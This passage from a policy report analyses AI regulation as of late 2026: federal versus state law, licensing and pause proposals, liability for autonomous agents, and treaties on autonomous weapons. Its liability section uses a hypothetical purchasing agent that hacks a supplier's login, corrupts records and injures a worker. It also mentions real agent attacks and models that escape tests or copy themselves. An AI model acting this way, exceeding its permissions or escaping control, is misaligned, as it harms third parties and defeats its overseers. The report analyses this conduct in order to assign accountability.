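
Companies argue for a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, because they would rather obey one law than many and because a model offered online is available in every state at once. This argument is stronger against rules that contradict each other than against rules that differ only in strictness, since a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The case for a federal floor, which states could exceed, is that the states have acted and Congress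 has not, so a weak federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave the country with less protection than it had before.

Opinion in Congress has moved toward federal AI rules that set a minimum and let states go further, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

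Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

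### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

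The quotations are awkward for the companies, since few industries describe their products this way. But the suit faces two obstacles that California's own case against OpenAI avoids. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the Attorney General. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff to deal with the problem. The larger obstacle is the remedy. Judges usually stop a particular unlawful practice, such as testing agents in an insecure environment. Most people expect a legislature, not a judge, to decide whether to halt a whole line of research at five companies.

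### Who should decide

Supporters of leaving companies free point first to competition with China. In the December 2025 order, Trump argued that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win. Supporters argue that if a Chinese company will soon build the same model, holding back an American one does little for safety and gives up whatever influence comes with being first. They add that companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, and that ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and negligence already apply to them.

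This argument is weakest where the harm falls on someone else. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and had agreed to nothing, so it could not protect itself by choosing a more careful supplier. A developer that spends an extra month on containment bears the whole delay but gets only part of the benefit. Leaving each company free to decide therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage, which may be why some of their leaders now ask for rules.

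Others would require disclosure and audits without giving the government a veto, since nobody yet knows how to define a safe model. Dozens of organisations accept part of this but consider it insufficient in a letter to Senate leaders published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want mandatory, independent audits, and they want the government to set the standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

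Audit disclosure rules are not designed to stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit. If an auditor reports in May that a company's containment is poor, the company can still release its next model in June. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Congress could fix this by having the regulator assign the auditors, a modest change that would have a large effect.

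Licensing goes further by making the company prove that a model is safe enough before releasing it. It is most justified for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because no later order can undo publication. The usual objection is that the tests are unreliable. As a rough illustration, suppose 10 of the next 500 advanced models are truly dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 8 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. Blocking that many safe models would be well worth it to prevent an attack on the power grid, but not to prevent a wave of spam. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason to limit licensing to the gravest risks rather than reject it altogether.

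A more troubling objection is that a government could misuse the power. Officials who can refuse to approve a model can also demand that it flatter them, and China's approval system tests for political content. To guard against this, a licensing law would need published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to the courts. The present American arrangement has none of these, so a licensing law that included them could be an improvement on informal pressure.

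Critics also suspect that large companies want licensing because it keeps out small ones. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*).

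Sacks's charge has some basis. A resident team of evaluators costs a new competitor nearly as much as it costs Anthropic, which has far more revenue to pay for it. But all of these duties would apply to Anthropic and none to a start-up that builds on other companies' models. The leaked October draft is better evidence for the charge than the November plan, because the draft would have left Anthropic with lighter duties than the competing bills. A company's motive does not settle whether a rule is good, and Schiff's bill, which Anthropic did not write, would require approval.

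People who favour a pause argue that none of this is fast enough, because companies are improving what models can do more quickly than anyone is learning to control them. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did.

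That failure illustrates the main problem with a pause: it works only if nearly everyone joins. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, the most capable models might come from somewhere with less outside scrutiny. An international agreement could in principle deal with this, since the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But inspectors would find it much harder to notice researchers improving their methods on computers they already have.

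Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes that a company that produces a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If the company produced such a model every six months, its researchers would have to rely on the older model for a third to a half of the time, and could use that time to check the new one. The rule would need a good definition of "much stronger", because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

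## Who is liable for what an autonomous AI does

If no authority stops a dangerous AI agent in time, the people it harms can still sue for compensation. To win, they usually have to show that a person was at fault or that a product was defective. Both are harder to show when an agent does damage that nobody intended or could have predicted in detail.

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes someone pay even if they were careful, for instance when they sold a defective product. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, as when an employer pays for what an employee did at work.

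### A purchasing agent breaks in

Suppose a furniture company builds a purchasing agent on a model rented from an AI developer, and tells the agent to get 5,000 hinges by Friday. The supplier's website rejects the order because another customer has reserved the stock. The agent finds a flaw in the supplier's login page, uses it to enter the stock system and cancels the reservation. It also corrupts the order records and sends a wrong instruction to an automated forklift, and the forklift breaks a warehouse worker's leg. The supplier spends €40,000 restoring its data and loses €160,000 in sales.

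| Rule | Status on 6 December 2026 | Who might pay the supplier | Who might pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | In force, with national differences | Either company, if it was careless | Either company, if it was careless |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December | Nobody | Both companies |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Either company, if it was careless | Either company, if it was careless |
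| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Either company, if it was careless | Either company, if it was careless |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory insurance for AI | Proposed in the EU in 2020, not adopted | An insurer, up to a limit | An insurer, up to a limit |
| Legal personhood for AI | Not adopted | The agent, if it has money | The agent, if it has money |

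### Suing for negligence

The supplier first has to find out whose agent broke in, which it may not be able to tell from its own records. It then has to prove that the furniture company or the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. For example, the furniture company may have let the agent send anything to any website without checking what it did, or the developer may have known from its tests that the model would sometimes hack a system to finish a task.

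Courts usually ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its details. Before July 2026, both the developer and the furniture company could have argued that nobody expected a purchasing agent to break into computers. Since the attack on Hugging Face, that argument is much weaker for the developer, though it might still succeed for the furniture company.

Each company can also blame the other. The developer can say the furniture company chose the agent's permissions, and the furniture company can say the developer never warned it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The evidence that would settle the dispute is in the companies' logs and test results, which the supplier does not have.

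If a human buyer had broken into the stock system to get the hinges, the furniture company might well have been vicariously liable, however carefully it had supervised him. An AI agent is not a person in law and cannot commit a wrong, so vicarious liability does not apply directly. Some legal scholars, including Anat Lior, would apply it by analogy. A good argument for doing so is that a company could otherwise reduce its liability by replacing an employee with software.

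### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Whoever provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

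A company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. The furniture company is therefore the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the injured worker can claim her whole loss from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other, but no contract between them can reduce what she receives.

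A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning in the manual does not make a dangerous product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The worker therefore does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the break-in, which would otherwise be the main difficulty in a claim about an agent.

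She must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A purchasing agent that hacks a supplier is arguably an equally obvious malfunction.

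If the court does not accept that, the worker can argue that the technology makes proof excessively difficult. She then only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in how the furniture company designed the agent, for example by adding hacking tools. Either company can use the "development risk" defence, which applies if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult to prove now that agents are publicly known to have broken into real companies. The supplier's insecure login page does not reduce what the two companies owe the worker.

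The supplier gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals ("natural persons"). A self-employed person is only partly protected. If an agent wrecked a laptop that a carpenter used for work and family photos, the carpenter could claim for the laptop and the photos but not for the business accounts on it. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they result from damage it covers. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so a model that escapes from a laboratory test may fall outside the directive.

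### Which countries are ready

Unlike a regulation, the EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

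If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. For a while, the worker's chances may depend on whether the warehouse is in Germany or Austria.

National laws will also differ permanently on some points. Covington (2025), another law firm, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions, and Reed Smith suggests this wording could conflict with the directive.

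The new rules cover only products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. If the furniture company started using its agent in November, the old law applies, unless a later update changes the agent so much that it counts as a new product.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who have to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

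*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament argued about this in October 2026. Socialist members wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a law that also covers testing and development, and compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but a fine does not compensate the supplier for the damage to its database.

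In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, says that neither European businesses nor the public are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. The supplier's case supports this, but the 2022 proposal would not have helped the supplier much. A purchasing agent is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The court could have presumed causation only if the supplier had proved carelessness and the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. Members who want to protect businesses need a stronger text than the one the Commission withdrew.

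### California's ban on one defence

California took a narrower approach. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section comes from Assembly Bill 316. The Assembly approved the bill's final version by 78 votes to 0, and it became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

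The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. If the three companies were in California, the supplier would still have to prove that the furniture company or the developer had failed to use ordinary care.

The law also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that no careful developer would have foreseen a break-in. Judges will have to distinguish between these similar arguments. A court may have to do this soon, because the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on AB 316.

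If the court found the supplier 25% responsible because it had ignored a known flaw in its login page, its compensation would fall by a quarter. The supplier could also lose the case because its losses were only financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers during a large gas leak but had suffered no physical injury or property damage. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether the court treated corrupted records as damaged property.

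### Making developers pay without fault

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this is strict liability, it would suit the supplier better than any adopted rule, because the supplier would have to prove that the developer's model broke in and caused the loss, but not that the developer was careless. The claim could still fail if the break-in did not count as unintended, for example because the furniture company had told the agent to get the hinges by any means necessary.

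Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

The case for strict liability is that the developer trained the model, knows the most about it and profits from it, whereas the supplier never agreed to take any risk. The main objection is that the developer did not choose the agent's permissions. If only the developer pays, the furniture company has little reason to restrict what its agent can do. Holding both liable, as the EU does for defective products, deals with this better.

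### Compulsory insurance

The right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and to require them to carry insurance. Its plan would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. It would also have stopped operators from escaping liability by blaming the AI's autonomous behaviour, as California did five years later. The Commission's 2022 proposal included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, only a commitment to review later whether they were needed.

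Insurance could also improve safety, since an insurer can inspect an agent's permissions and charge careful companies less. This works only if the insurer does inspect them. Bauer argues that customers learn nothing about a company from its insurance, however large the cover, if the insurer does not monitor the company.

Insurers have little experience from which to price the risk of AI agents, and some policies have excluded generative AI since January 2026. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the agents. A ban may be reasonable for an agent that controls a power station, but it would be excessive for one that orders supplies such as hinges.

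### Making the agent itself liable

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI. Idaho passed a law against granting it in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

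The practical objection is that an agent has no assets of its own. If the furniture company gave its agent legal personality and €1,000, the supplier could win a judgment for €200,000 but collect only €1,000, and the company would not owe the rest. A fine would not deter the agent unless someone had trained it to care about money. Opponents also worry that legal duties would bring legal rights, such as a right not to be switched off, which would make human control harder.

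Defenders of legal personhood for AI agents point out that companies are legal persons, although they have no minds or bodies. They add that the law could require each agent to hold enough money to pay its victims. This might help if an agent had copied itself onto strangers' computers and nobody could find its owner. But somebody has to provide the money, and a legislature that can require that can also require insurance without making the agent a person.

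### Whether liability comes too late

Supporters of liability argue that it encourages developers to keep their models under control without requiring a regulator to know what a safe model looks like. A developer that expects to pay for every break-in its models commit has a reason to train them not to hack, to monitor them and to warn customers. Because the developer pays for whatever harm occurs, this incentive extends to kinds of harm that no legislator thought to list. Liability also gives victims a reason to investigate, which helps when regulators have few staff.

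One objection to relying on liability is that a court acts only after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million a year, because it would go bankrupt. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $100 million a year on precautions that removed the risk. Some disasters could also leave no working courts, or no one to sue.

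One reply is that small accidents and disasters often have the same causes. A developer that improves its monitoring because of lawsuits over hinges is also better protected against an agent that attacks a power grid. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a minor accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. If the break-in at the supplier showed that the developer had run a one-in-a-million risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $1 million. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But courts have no reliable way to estimate such a probability, and California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

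This reply also assumes that small accidents will come first. If a model behaved well until nobody could stop it, no one would have had a reason to sue before then. For risks of that kind, governments need powers they can use before any harm occurs. Liability is much better suited to cases like the supplier's, where the damage is limited and the companies can pay, but the EU's new directive does not cover the supplier.

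## Human control over weapons

Most civilian AI laws leave out the armed forces. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's convention also exclude defence. The EU exemption is limited to exclusive use, so if a company sells the same image recognition software to farmers for counting sheep and to an army for finding tanks, the Act still covers the sales to farmers. The EU's legislators explained in the preamble that they made this exemption because member states are responsible for their own national security and international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

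Military AI is subject to the law of war, each country's own military rules and several political statements. No binding treaty covers autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate it.

| Instrument | Status on 6 December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | In force, with no rule written for autonomous weapons | States and individuals |
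| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | In force, with no protocol on autonomous weapons | Its 128 parties |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Adopted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Nobody |
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force, last confirmed revision in January 2023 | The US Department of Defense |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Open for endorsement since 2023 | Nobody |
| REAIM summit documents | Issued in 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Nobody |
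| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Made in November 2024 | Nobody |

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A person switches the weapon on, but its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. For example, a drone is autonomous if it circles over an area and dives at anything with the radar signal of an air-defence battery, but not if a pilot watches the video and chooses the target, even if software keeps the drone steady. AI is not part of the definition, and a landmine roughly fits it.

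According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American definitions also depend mainly on the human operator's role. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further operator action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of military doctrine and policy. An army could therefore change its doctrine or policy to make such a weapon autonomous without modifying the hardware.

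In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines them, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text may help later negotiators, but it does not restrict any weapon.

### What the law of war already requires

Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including new ones. Its main rules are in the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The protocol also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The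 United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law and reviews its own weapons.

None of these rules requires a person to approve each attack. But they require judgements that so far only people have had to make, such as whether the harm to civilians is "excessive". Supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree about whether an officer can make those judgements in advance for an attack that a machine carries out.

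### Control and judgment

Campaigners began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a requirement for autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states supported it in a joint statement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. No treaty defines the phrase. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it: the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as whether a building is a school, and at least one person must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. The Red Cross has more practical proposals, including limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes, with a person able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

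Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, refers to human judgment rather than human control. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Control implies some ability to influence the weapon while it operates, whereas a commander may finish exercising judgment before launch. "Appropriate" also allows the amount of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation.

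Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy any air-defence radar they find within 100 square kilometres over two hours. She knows that the drones recognise these radars reliably and that no civilian owns one. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but she has exercised judgment about the target, place and time, so the mission could satisfy the directive. Many supporters of meaningful human control would also accept it, because the limits are narrow. Most of them would object if she told the drones to attack armed men instead, because software cannot reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier who is surrendering. The directive does not prohibit such a mission outright. Whether the mission was lawful would depend on tests, legal review and what a commander considered appropriate.

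*Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, interprets the standard more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators still be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions "when necessary". That would make the two phrases close in meaning, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the American phrase has lacked a clear definition. America's allies have not settled on one wording either. The Cove quotes British policy documents that use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control".

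The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons, and senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It would not apply if the department sent an AI agent to break into an enemy's power grid, even though the attack on Hugging Face showed that hacking agents can go after targets nobody gave them.

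The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Another update was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security. A blog post by Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company, reports that a presidential memorandum set a deadline of about 3 September for that update, but it does not establish whether the department met the deadline. The department is also preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

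A department can rewrite its own directive, so some senators want to put parts of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association, rules that a Senate panel approved would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or end an attack, and to record how they selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would also prohibit the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, again without describing what that judgment involves.

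### The talks at the United Nations

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations transcript. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then had to decide in November 2026 what to do with these elements. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks each year.

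The proposal had majority support early in the conference, but delegates weakened it line by line. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the last night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the other phrase.

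States gave the expert group a mandate to write an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. The claim has some merit, since the group's task has grown from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. But the countries that blocked a treaty this time can do so again in 2028.

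The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes are a better guide to what most governments want.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026, First Committee only | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The UN General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and the full Assembly normally votes on its drafts in December. Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the convention's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft was firmer and called on them to "advance to negotiations". Support has barely changed since 2024, but the United States and Israel have voted against the resolutions since 2025. The United Nations lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting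 against the 2024 resolution.

Some observers want governments to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to control, though it could still discourage other countries from buying them. Such a treaty can also lose members, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

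### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia. The declaration asks states to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways and to train personnel not to rely too heavily on AI. It has no enforcement mechanism and does not require a person to approve an attack. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 dropped this.

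The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, around 60 countries, including China, supported a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its still more specific final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

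### What the United States and China have agreed

When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. This was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance. It covered only the decision, not the information used to make it. If an AI warning system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, a president would still decide how to respond, but would have only a few minutes and would be relying on false information.

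*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the November 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen included the principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This principle is broader than the Lima statement but does not mention weapons. Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

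Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The claim is therefore an American official's account of a conversation. Even if China confirmed it, "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button at the end.

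### The case for a treaty

The UN and the Red Cross want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their operator cannot predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

The main argument for the ban on targeting people is human dignity. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST argues that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, killing a person is wrong unless somebody has at least considered that person's life, however accurate the weapon. A good reply is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider anyone individually either, and that death by shelling is no more dignified. This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely wrong, but the artillery crew can still cease fire if it learns that the people there are surrendering.

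Supporters also argue that nobody would be accountable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a drone kills someone after mistaking an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the programmer and the commander who expected it to work have probably committed no crime. The United States replies that the people who design, approve and use the weapon remain responsible. A state is responsible for what its forces do, and a commander who knew that the drone often made this mistake could be guilty. The reply is weaker when the failure is unexpected, because it is unclear what offence the people who designed, approved or used the weapon committed.

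Autonomous weapons could also escalate conflicts. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a resolution that warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Two opposing drone fleets could start a battle before either government knew about it. On the other hand, losing machines may provoke a country less than losing soldiers. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off a strike because he thought killing about 150 people was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone had human operators, though, and the example also shows the value of giving leaders time to reconsider.

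The resolution also mentions the spread of these weapons to armed groups. A treaty could require states to restrict sales of the components most useful for building such weapons, though it would not bind a terrorist who adds targeting software to a commercial drone.

### The case against a treaty

Russia maintains that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. An indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether a person or a computer aims it, so a new ban might add nothing. The best counterargument is that existing rules do not specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's behaviour, or how long it may search for targets unsupervised. States also review the legality of their own weapons, usually in secret. Governments could agree on limits without changing the principles of humanitarian law, as they did when they banned blinding lasers.

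Verification is harder, because two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval, and an army can change that with an update. Supporters of a treaty note that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet armies have not adopted such weapons widely. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because blinding lasers offered little military advantage, whereas an autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, which gives an army at war a strong reason to cheat. Requiring tamper-resistant records of each attack would help investigators only if the army handed the records over.

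Opponents also argue that precise machines could save civilians. Software does not panic, seek revenge or fire first to protect itself, and a drone can wait for a clearer view where a frightened soldier might shoot. This is a serious argument against banning all autonomy, which the Red Cross's proposal would not do, since it would still allow systems that shoot down missiles. The argument is less convincing for weapons that target people. A missile can hit the right window and still kill the wrong person, and the same software error can be present in thousands of drones. To support their argument, opponents would need evidence from realistic conditions that the machine identifies people better than trained soldiers do, and armies rarely publish such evidence.

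### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. Abraham's sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helps analysts cross-check information.

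Whether or not Lavender was used this way, such an arrangement is a good test of human control. Suppose an operator receives a list of 100 people, ten of whom are civilians, and spends 20 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If she sees only a name, a photograph and a score, she has almost no chance of finding the ten civilians, even if she doesn't over-rely on the software. Spending ten minutes on each person would take nearly 17 hours, and would help only if she could also see the evidence behind the score.

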